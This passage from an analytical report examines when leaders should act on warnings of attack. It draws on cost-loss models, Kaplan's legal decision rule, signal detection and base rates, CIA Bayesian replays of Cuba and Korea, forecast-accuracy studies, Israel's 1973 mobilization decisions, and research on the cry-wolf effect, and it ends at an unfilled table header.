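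### Storms and trials

Meteorologists worked out this threshold long ago using what they call the *cost-loss model*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather forecaster, traces the model to a 1952 paper by J. C. Thompson, and Jewson and colleagues base their version on one Allan Murphy published in 1969. The basic model leaves out q because it assumes that protection works completely, so a user should protect whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L. Forecasters still use the model to judge their own work. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) scores forecasts of extreme rain by how much they would reduce a user's expenses at a given ratio of cost to loss. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no more useful than long-run averages scores 0.

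*The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) estimated for NASA that better forecasting could save the United States $739 million a year. Of this, $322 million required no scientific advance. Forecasters only had to tell users how uncertain each forecast was, so that users could act at the probability that suited their own costs. Intelligence analysts have the same reason to report a probability, because an analyst who reports only "attack" or "no attack" has chosen a single threshold for every response.

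Lawyers arrived at the rule from a different direction. In 1968 John Kaplan used decision theory to ask how sure a court should be before it convicts. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* sets out his argument, let Dg be the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. If P is the probability of guilt, the court should convict when P × Dg is greater than (1 − P) × Di, or

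P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is about 91 percent. Among earlier English jurists, Sir John Fortescue chose twenty in the 1460s, which gives about 95 percent, and Sir Matthew Hale chose five in the 1670s, which gives about 83 percent. *Leveraging Surprise* (Risinger 2018) recounts this history and warns against treating the saying as mathematics. Blackstone was telling juries to be very careful, and courts could reach a ten-to-one ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions just by acquitting more guilty people. The 91 percent figure therefore illustrates Kaplan's rule, but Blackstone probably would not have recognized it.

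In a civil suit, the two errors seem about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. Someone bears the loss however the court rules, because refusing damages leaves it with the injured person. A criminal court, by contrast, can acquit without having to punish anyone else.

Put the alert from the starting example into Kaplan's formula, with the missed attack in place of the wrongful acquittal and the needless alert in place of the wrongful conviction. The missed attack is 49 times as bad, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 49), or 2 percent. The rule that sets a high bar for prison sets a low one for alerts because the expensive mistake is now on the other side. An innocent defendant may lose years of freedom, while a peaceful neighbor usually loses very little when the country next door disperses its bombers. (A preventive attack on that neighbor would be much closer to a conviction, and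 would need far stronger evidence.)

### Objections

Many people doubt that the costs can be measured on one scale, because dead soldiers, lost wages and damaged alliances have no common unit. Even for the four possible outcomes of a trial, legal scholars still disagree about how desirable each one is after more than half a century of work, according to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that the usefulness of mathematical methods at trial had been greatly exaggerated, and that they would conflict with other values a trial should protect. Risinger adds that numbers drawn from personal belief look more precise than they are, and that different people will give very different ones.

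These are good reasons to distrust a threshold of exactly 2 percent. But a leader who refuses to compare the costs still has to choose, and that choice implies a comparison. If a leader believes that dispersing aircraft would halve the losses from an attack, but won't disperse them at a 10 percent chance of attack, the leader is treating dispersal as more costly than a twentieth of the full losses. Stating that judgment openly is better, because others can then object to it.

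Rough ranges are often enough. Suppose a leader can say only that C is between 0.5 and 2, L between 50 and 200, and q between 0.25 and 0.75. The threshold is then between 0.3 and 16 percent. If analysts put the chance of attack at 30 percent, the leader should act without refining the figures. An estimate of 5 percent falls within the threshold's range, so the leader has to find out more about the costs or make a political judgment about them.

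The two errors also harm different people. Reservists and their employers bear much of the burden of mobilization, while people near the border may suffer most from an attack. Officials who count only their own share of the harm will get the threshold wrong. If a commander's budget pays for the whole alert in the starting example, but the commander counts only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises from 2 to 10 percent. A minister who expects blame for a missed attack and pays nothing for alerts will set the threshold too low.

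Risinger accepts personal estimates of probability when the person making them will bear the cost of error, "but not otherwise." A government can't meet that condition, because it puts other people at risk whether or not it mobilizes. It can count everyone's costs and compensate those who bear the cost of precautions that protect others. The formula adds up total costs but doesn't account for fairness, so a government must decide separately whether one group should bear the cost for another.

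The most awkward objection is that a large enough disaster seems to justify acting on any chance at all, because the threshold shrinks toward zero as L grows. If C is 1, q is 0.5 and L is one million, the threshold is 1 in 500,000, which no intelligence service can tell from 1 in 5 million.

Critics make much the same complaint about the *precautionary principle*, an idea from environmental law about acting before the science is certain. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weaker versions such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. He objects to the strong version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and demands regulation even without evidence that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond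 the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk.

Friedman (2008), in *The Terrible "Ifs"*, accuses American defense planners of the same mistake and cites Vice President Cheney's "one percent doctrine" as an example. If there is a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 problem, he writes, nobody should pay more than $100 to prevent it. Someone who treats the problem as certain would pay almost $10,000. The threshold formula gives the same $100 limit, and a lower one when a measure works only partly. A measure that would prevent half the damage is worth at most $50.

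The risk of provocation also limits how far the threshold can fall. If the response might itself cause a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, a larger L raises the expected loss from acting as well as from not acting. As L grows, the cost of the alert eventually stops mattering, and the threshold settles at r/(q + r). With q at 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of provocation, that is about 2 percent, however terrible the war would be. This puts a number on Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own. The argument is strong for nuclear alerts but doesn't apply to precautions that provoke no one, such as stockpiling bandages.

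For cheap and harmless precautions, the formula recommends acting on small chances, and this is often right. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Thompson thought that businesses with limited capital would go further than the formula and give up some average savings to avoid a run of losses that could ruin them. A country that might not survive a defeat has a similar reason for caution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophe, partly because people underestimate the expected loss from catastrophic risks.

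But money spent on one remote danger is not available for another, and anyone can invent a disaster large enough to outweigh a small probability. The formula can't be used to detect such inventions, because it takes the probability, p, as given. A leader has to ask why the analysts put the chance at one in a thousand and not one in a million. For most attacks, the answer has to begin with how often such attacks happen.

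## Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Most of an intelligence service's alarms can be false even if it is very good at recognizing preparations for an attack, because attacks are rare. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the situation a week from now will usually be much the same as it is today. There are therefore far more occasions for a false alarm than for a true one.

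### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

*Signal detection theory* deals with telling a signal from background noise when the two can look alike. It grew out of work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft. In its terms, a correct warning is a *hit* and a missed attack is a *miss*.

Suppose analysts could score every tense situation by how alarming it looked. Situations that led to an attack would score higher on average, but the scores would overlap, because an army on exercise can look like an army about to invade. The analysts would have to choose a cut-off and raise an alarm whenever a score was above it. Their *hit rate* is the share of situations leading to an attack in which they raise an alarm, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of the other situations in which they raise one.

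Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Telling the cases apart better can raise the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate.

A *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off for raising an alarm. Analysts who guess at random produce a diagonal line, since they are as likely to raise an alarm in a quiet case as before an attack. Better analysts produce a curve that bows toward the corner where the hit rate is 100 percent and the false alarm rate is zero. The area under the curve measures how well analysts tell attack cases from quiet ones, whatever cut-off they use. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack case looks more alarming to them than a randomly chosen quiet one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

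### One attack in a hundred cases

Suppose a service reviews 10,000 tense situations, of which 1 percent end in an attack. It detects 90 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the quiet cases.

| | An attack is coming | No attack is coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

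Only 90 of the 585 alarms come before an attack, so the chance of attack after an alarm is about 15 percent. Many people expect a figure near 90 percent because they confuse the chance of an alarm before an attack with the chance of an attack after an alarm. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of attack from 1 percent to 15 percent, while silence lowers it to about 0.1 percent.

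A leader can be right to act on such an alarm. The alert that costs 1 and saves 50 if an attack comes has a threshold of 2 percent, and ordering it after all 585 alarms would cost 585 and save 4,500. But if the response cost 10, the threshold would be 20 percent, and responding to every alarm would cost 5,850 to save the same 4,500.

Alarms are much less reliable when attacks are rarer. If only one case in a thousand ended in an attack, the same service would raise about 55 false alarms for each true one. The chance of an attack after an alarm would then be about 1.8 percent, slightly too low to justify even the cheap alert.

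The base rate is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on what counts as a case. Countries attack their neighbors in a tiny share of all weeks, but in a larger share of the weeks when they have massed troops on the border. Analysts can start from either figure, but if they start from the second, they can't count the massed troops again as new evidence.

### Where to put the cut-off

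A service that faces rarer attacks should demand stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. How much stronger follows from a rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, which Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, explained to other intelligence officers:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the new evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as likely the evidence is if an attack is coming as it is if none is. In the example, an alarm is 18 times as likely when an attack is coming (90 percent) as when none is (5 percent). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or the same 15 percent probability.

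An alert is worthwhile when the odds of attack are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed attack. For the cheap alert, a missed attack is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, so the odds have to be better than 1 to 49. Putting this into Bayes's rule gives the weakest evidence that justifies an alarm:

lowest likelihood ratio = odds against attack × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

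At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds against attack are 99 to 1. If a missed attack is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, evidence justifies an alarm when it is about twice as likely before an attack as in a quiet case (99 × 1/49 ≈ 2). At a base rate of one in a thousand, the evidence has to be about 20 times as likely. If the two errors were equally bad, it would have to be 99 times as likely even at the 1 percent base rate.

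The next table varies the example service's cut-off for raising an alarm but keeps its ability to tell attacks from quiet cases the same. It assumes that the scores for attacks and for quiet cases follow bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the total loss over 10,000 cases if the government orders the cheap alert after every alarm and loses 100 whenever it is unprepared for an attack. Without any alerts, the loss would be 10,000.

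| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Chance of attack after an alarm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 97% | 6% | 6,800 |
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 6,100 |
| 1% | 73% | 42% | 6,500 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 81% | 7,900 |

The loss is lowest in the row where 85 percent of the alarms are false. For most of its alarms to be correct, the service would have to miss about a third of all attacks. When attacks are rare and responding to a false alarm does little harm, a service whose alarms are usually correct is probably raising too few.

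The 15 percent is also only an average. The weakest evidence that sets off an alarm raises the chance of attack to about 2 percent, and the strongest raises it to near certainty. A leader who hears only that there is an alarm can't tell how strong the evidence is.

### Replaying Cuba and Korea

Some dangers have no base rate because they have never happened. By early 1962 the Soviet Union had not sent strategic missiles to any foreign country. Agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba more than 200 times, and aerial photography had confirmed none of the reports.

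In 1967 the CIA tested Bayes's rule by replaying the months before the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick recounts that the test started with odds of 10 to 1 against a missile shipment as of January 1962. For each piece of evidence, the analysts judged how much more likely it was if missiles were coming, and how far they trusted the source. In one report, a Cuban official, possibly Che Guevara, called the NATO countries a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. The analysts judged this and similar hints to be one and a half times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but gave the reports only an even chance of being accurate. With that discount, the hints would shorten the odds from 10 to 1 against to about 8 to 1.

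The probability rose from 9 percent in January to 25 percent by mid-September, when the odds were 3 to 1 against, or slightly more in Grabo's account. It reached 50 percent by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the missiles' discovery.

In the published estimate of September 1962, analysts judged a deployment unlikely, and the replay gives the same result. But a one in four chance of strategic missiles in Cuba would have justified many precautions, starting with more reconnaissance flights. A reader who saw only "unlikely" could not have known whether the analysts meant 25 percent or 2 percent.

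The replay's result also depended heavily on the starting odds. Between January and October the evidence multiplied the odds by ten, so an analyst who began at 100 to 1 against would have reached only 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick acknowledged that the many reports on Cuba covered few separate subjects, which left few opportunities for the evidence to outweigh the starting odds. He suggested that analysts might do best to tell leaders how far the odds had moved.

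The CIA also reconstructed the Chinese intervention in Korea, in a report that *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020) dates to 1968. This is probably the reconstruction that put the odds of major intervention at 3 to 1 by mid-November 1950. Grabo believes the warning analysts who had done the most research would have put the odds higher at the time, perhaps at 5 to 1.

Both replays concern crises that ended in a surprise. They suggest that the method might have caught two dangers that analysts underrated, but they can't show how many false alarms it would raise in crises that ended without one. Grabo adds that such studies may omit the irrelevant reports that analysts had to read at the time, and that nobody can recreate the pressure those analysts were under. Testing the method on current events would be fairer, but Zlotnick pointed out that the status quo usually continues, so researchers would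 need a great many tests to include a few surprises.

Hindsight can also make evidence look stronger than it was. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbor, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. By the time the troops move, the analyst already expects at least heavy pressure on the neighbor. Troop movements fit pressure almost as well as they fit an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of invasion barely change. If an invasion follows, investigators will probably treat the same movements as an obvious sign.

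### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Few intelligence services know their own hit and false alarm rates, because most do not track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). American agencies tried to track theirs during the early Cold War, using postmortems and "validity studies", but eventually gave up (Marchio, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*).

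The best evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined 1,514 forecasts by fifteen Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the analysts' unit checked the outcomes. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. The area under their ROC curve was 0.94.

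If anything, the Canadians were too cautious. Their forecasts would have matched events better if they had said 90 percent instead of 75, and 10 percent instead of 25. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covered 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". These were also accurate but too cautious, and their accuracy did not seem to be due to easy topics.

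Zlotnick describes similar caution in experiments at the University of Michigan, where students read invented reports about a possible war. When their own judgments of the separate reports implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically settled on 2 to 1.

The Canadian analysts' results are impressive, but they don't show that alarms about rare attacks are usually right, because the events the analysts forecast were not rare. Mandel and Barnes's statistics imply that either about 40 percent or about 60 percent of those events happened. The service in the example, which faces rare attacks, would have an area under the curve of about 0.98, better than the Canadians', even though 85 percent of its alarms are false.

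Other studies have found overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners how likely it was that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.

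The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question suggested. Jeffrey Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to pairs of questions like this one should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. An analyst who keeps asking whether an attack is coming may make the same mistake. Friedman advises considering several possibilities together, which for troops on a border might be an exercise, a bluff and an invasion.

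The Canadian analysts had time to think, and their managers reviewed their work, whereas Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly. The Canadian results are therefore probably the better guide to a finished intelligence report, and Friedman's to an official's first reaction in a crisis. Neither study can show whether an attack that analysts put at 2 percent has a 2 percent chance. A service would need roughly a thousand such forecasts to tell 2 percent from 1 percent with much confidence, and that difference can determine whether the cheap alert is justified.

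### Records that mislead

Even a long record of forecasts can mislead. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) repeats a story about a researcher who supposedly worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worried colleagues came to him predicting war, and each time he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If they came once a year, he was right about 96 percent of the time, but he missed both world wars. His false alarm rate and his hit rate were both zero, as they would be for anyone who never raised an alarm.

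A successful warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards if it leads the enemy to call off an attack. Avi Shlaim made this point in a 1976 article on the Yom Kippur War, which Betts cites.

Suppose that in the example the alerts deter a third of the attacks that the service detects. The record will then contain 60 attacks after 585 alarms, so the chance of an attack after an alarm will seem to be 10 percent instead of 15. If the alerts deter every detected attack, the service will look worse than useless even though it has prevented 90 attacks, because the record will contain 585 alarms with no attack and 10 attacks with no alarm.

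*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms." This doesn't mean that most apparent false alarms were successes. Even if the alerts in the example deterred every attack they could, 495 of the 585 alarms would still be false. A service that wants credit for preventing an attack needs evidence that the enemy was planning one, such as captured orders or later testimony from enemy officers.

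Ikani proposes grading warnings by degree instead of calling each one a success or a failure, and grades three cases this way. The scheme has five grades, from full success to complete failure, and applies them separately to the analysis, to how the warning traveled through the government, and to how leaders received it. If leaders consider a warning and reject it on its merits, that does not count as a failure.

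| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

Separate grades make it easier to see what went wrong. US intelligence knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network. But when an FBI agent phoned the committee that September, the operator put him through to the general help desk, and the committee did not fully cooperate until the following June. Better analysis would not have fixed these problems. Ikani also counts the American warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a full success because it was accurate and the US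 government believed it, even though it did not stop the invasion.

The grades are more useful than a simple count of attacks predicted and missed, but they don't show how often the same officials raised false alarms. To find that out, a service would have to record the probability of attack it estimated in every tense situation it reviewed, including those where it decided not to warn.

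## What false alarms cost

A service that detects most rare attacks will also raise many false alarms, so leaders need to know what each one costs. The cost of a response, C, which this report has so far treated as a single figure, has several parts, and a government doesn't always incur all of them. The fuel used, working days lost and fatigue among soldiers are the same whether or not an attack comes, but people become less likely to believe the next warning only if there is no attack.

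Israel in 1973 illustrates nearly every kind of cost. Against a large attack, it relied on reservists to hold the territory it had captured from Egypt and Syria in 1967, so a full alert meant taking people away from their jobs.

### What an alert uses up

In the spring of 1973 the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered measures to ready the army for a possible war that summer. He later testified that they cost 60 million Israeli pounds over the existing budget, or about $14 million at the official exchange rate. Ynet's *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public* gives the figure in shekels, but Israel's currency was then the pound. The figure covers only the army's spending, not what employers lose when their workers report for duty.

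Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought preventing such costs was part of his job. He told a colleague that military intelligence should "safeguard the nation's nerves" and not undermine the economy, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Obituary Major General Eli Zeira*. An intelligence chief with this attitude may lower his estimate of the threat because acting on it would be expensive. The government should consider the expense when it sets the threshold for acting, but the expense should not affect the estimate.

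False alarms can also hurt politicians. Kalman and Di-Nur cite the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who argues that the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, feared political damage to himself and his party if the army called people up needlessly during Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

Long alerts also wear forces out and take time and money away from improving them. When investigators later asked Elazar why he hadn't kept the army at its highest state of alert, he replied that in 1972 he had told his headquarters to invest more in strengthening the army and less in daily readiness. Constant alert, he said, could have left the army worse prepared if the war had come years later.

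Fear of provoking a war, which raises the threshold in the formula, also held Israel back. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, describes a fear that total mobilization would lead to escalation. Egypt and Syria had agreed on 22 September to attack on 6 October, so an Israeli call-up in the last two weeks could not have provoked a war that wasn't already coming. Israel's leaders, however, didn't know about this agreement.

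A country that looks like the aggressor can also lose its allies' support. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to strike first on 6 October. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* records that she later told her ministers Israel might have received nothing from the United States if it had started the war. Calling up reservists carries less of this risk than an air strike, but Dayan still worried about it.

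Finally, a government that reacts to secret information may reveal its source. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* describes Israel's taps on Arab communication lines. Israeli intelligence held them in reserve because switching them on too early might expose them. Dayan and Elazar accepted Zeira's low estimate of the danger partly because they believed the taps would warn them in time.

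The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, criticized Zeira for "exaggerated caution" because he had not used all his means of gathering information, which probably included the taps. His low estimate made risking the taps seem wasteful, and without them he was less likely to discover that the estimate was wrong.

### The quiet spring of 1973

Israel had an earlier scare in November 1972, when Mossad sources reported that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting Meir called on 1 December, where Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero." Elazar accepted his estimate but wanted the army to prepare anyway, because Sadat could act illogically. In the following weeks, Israel learned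 that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

In April 1973 a good source reported that war might break out that summer. Zeira rated the chances slim, and sometimes very slim, which Elazar said meant in the army's usage that war would not happen. Elazar also thought the probability was low, but he considered it the highest since 1967. He told Meir that Egypt was thinking and talking about war and would eventually go to war.

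Other reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. Dayan and Elazar prepared the army for war in an operation called Blue-White, and the army called up some reservists, although historians disagree about why. No attack came, and the Egyptian army stood down. According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm.

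### October

The signs were much stronger in the autumn. Foreign intelligence sources gave Israel eleven warnings of war in September, and on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Syria would use 1,400 tanks on the Golan Heights, where Israel had 177, according to CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary of the inquiry with translated minutes of cabinet consultations. The commission found that the enemy's deployment along the front lines was unprecedented in size.

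Military intelligence explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian forces as part of an exercise. On 5 October, though its officers were starting to have doubts, it still called the probability of war low, or "lower than low." Elazar's alert that day covered only the regular army.

By 8:05 the next morning, after the Mossad's best source had warned of an attack that evening, Elazar and Dayan were arguing about how many reservists to call. Elazar wanted 200,000 at once. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, with more to follow if things got worse, because a full call-up would look as though Israel were starting a war. Elazar agreed that people would say so but preferred that to losing. Meir chose the larger number. The first reservists were just arriving at their bases when the war began that afternoon, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*.

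Israel lost 2,569 soldiers in the war. In JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, Elazar admitted that the war would "undoubtedly have looked different" if the army had called up its reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier.

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Officers had clung to what they called "the conception," the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Zeira had also promised that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the commission found no grounds for this. Finally, his officers had received many warnings in the last days before the war and explained them away to fit the conception.

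The commission also blamed Elazar. It held that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The forces facing Israel were enough to justify a call-up. The commission recommended that Elazar and Zeira lose their posts, but found that Dayan had not been obliged to go beyond his generals' advice. Elazar resigned, complaining that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria.

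### Did the May alert cause the October failure?

The commission did not list the May alert among its three reasons. The best-known evidence that the alert mattered is a footnote in Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision*. It reports a November 1977 conversation with Michael Handel, who had written a study of the surprise. Handel told Betts that Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than in October. According to Handel, Elazar complained that being wrong in May had left him unable to argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he could not influence his colleagues when he was right.

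This complaint is reported secondhand and only partly fits the other evidence. Elazar testified that he too had assumed the Egyptian exercise would not turn into a war, because military intelligence was so certain. The commission faulted him for not recommending a call-up earlier in the week, which suggests that he had never argued for one, rather than lost the argument. When he did press for 200,000 reservists on 6 October, he won, although by then Meir also had the Mossad's warning.

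The false alarm may still have affected what Elazar believed or was willing to propose. According to QOSHE's account, neither he nor Dayan would readily challenge Zeira's analyses after May. A false alarm harms the reputation of whoever raised it, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but it also improves the reputation of whoever said that nothing would happen.

Zeira deserved very little of this extra trust. Neither man gave a figure, but suppose that in April Elazar had put the chance of war at 20 percent and Zeira at 5 percent. A quiet summer then had an 80 percent chance if Elazar was right and a 95 percent chance if Zeira was. A colleague who began by trusting the two estimates equally should have ended the summer only about 54 percent confident in Zeira's. If war had come, that colleague should have been 80 percent confident in Elazar's. When both sides think an attack is unlikely,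 the lack of one is weak evidence about which of them judged better.

The May alarm may not have been false. According to QOSHE, Sadat intended to attack in May but postponed because President Hafez Assad of Syria needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, Elazar had judged the danger correctly, and Zeira's forecast proved right only by luck. Many Israelis have claimed that the alert itself deterred the attack.

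*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects that claim. Using Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings from the time, it argues that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack that spring, and that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent. On this account, the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and the other measures were meant for the medium and long term.

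The minutes are better evidence of what Israeli leaders thought than later memories are. But they can't show what Sadat intended, and the Egyptian memoirs the article relies on for this may be unreliable too. If Sadat postponed the attack for Assad's sake, the Israeli alert didn't prevent it. But the article weakens Handel's explanation, because if Israel's leaders never expected war in May, they had less reason to lose faith in Elazar when none came.

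The spring measures also did some good. The army revised its plans down to the division level, and the government directed it to be ready for war by the end of the summer. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* attributes this to the arrival of Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters in Egypt in April. These aircraft gave Egypt the means to strike inside Israel, so even under the conception, Israel could no longer dismiss the chance of war.

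It is hard to say how much the preparations helped in October. The Agranat Commission praised the army for mobilizing its reserves at unprecedented speed, and the spring's work may have contributed to that. But the commission also found that the army had no detailed plan for the regular forces alone to stop a surprise attack on both fronts. The army had planned more thoroughly for a war that would begin after a proper warning.

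If an alert leaves an army better prepared, its net cost is lower than the amount spent on it. Blue-White might have been worth the $14 million as an exercise alone, but it would have been more useful if leaders had remembered in October why they had ordered it.

### Testing the cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the loss of belief in warnings, or of response to them, after repeated false alarms. In one apparent example, the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for Germany's attack on Western Europe on 10 May 1940. Grabo attributes the disbelief that met the last warning to Hitler's repeated postponements of the attack. A warning that was correct when the analyst gave it can damage belief as much as a mistaken one if the enemy then changes the plan.

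Cases like these all ended in disaster, so they can't show how large the effect usually is. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory and published the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, canceled it and threatened them again, while measuring bodily signs of fear such as heart rate. The second threat frightened them less. But fear only roughly predicts what people will do, and a calm person may respond to a warning better than a terrified one.

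About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that similar tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

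This is the strongest evidence for the effect because it measures harm rather than opinions. But the study didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms has merit (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

Even with a substantial cry-wolf effect, a tornado warning system in which most warnings were false may have been close to the best available balance. In their 2009 study, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not have saved lives just by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

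Surveys have found a much smaller effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions were unrelated to the actual false alarm ratio in their county. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they would protect themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

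Survey answers are weaker evidence than what people do when the siren sounds, but these results still make the tornado casualties harder to explain. If people don't know how often their local warnings are false, they can't be deliberately discounting warnings for that reason. They may instead remember only that nothing happened the last time they went to the basement, or local officials may become less careful. Part of the difference in casualties may also have nothing to do with false alarms.

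Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in 2015 with a game about winter roads. In each round, players saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, then chose between paying for salt and risking a large penalty if the roads froze. The researchers varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. Players made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice.

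Players who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported that people are more likely to trust a warning that includes a probability.

People may become more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of this effect, told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that much research "hints" at it. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The effect is probably real, but it varies widely, and a single false alarm may do little.

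None of these studies tested heads of government. A town gets many tornado warnings, while a prime minister may see only a few serious warnings of war, and she hears them from people she knows. False alarms could affect her less, because she can ask what went wrong, or more, because one embarrassing mistake may make her doubt the same officer at the next meeting.

### How much lost belief should raise the threshold

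Lost belief can be added to the formula for the action threshold. Let B be the expected cost of the belief lost in a false alarm. The government pays B only when it responds and no attack comes, so a response is worthwhile when

C + (1 − p)B < pqL

and the threshold becomes

p* = (C + B) / (qL + B)

B depends on how much less likely leaders are to respond to the next warning, and on how likely a real attack is before their trust recovers. In the earlier example of the cheap alert, ignoring a correct warning leaves the government 49 worse off. If a false alarm makes leaders 10 percentage points less likely to respond to the next correct warning, and they have a 5 percent chance of receiving one before their trust recovers, B is 0.1 × 0.05 × 49, or about 0.25.

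The table gives the thresholds for that alert and for a response that costs 10 but saves the same 50.

| Effect of a false alarm | Chance of a correct warning before belief recovers | Threshold if the response costs 1 | Threshold if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
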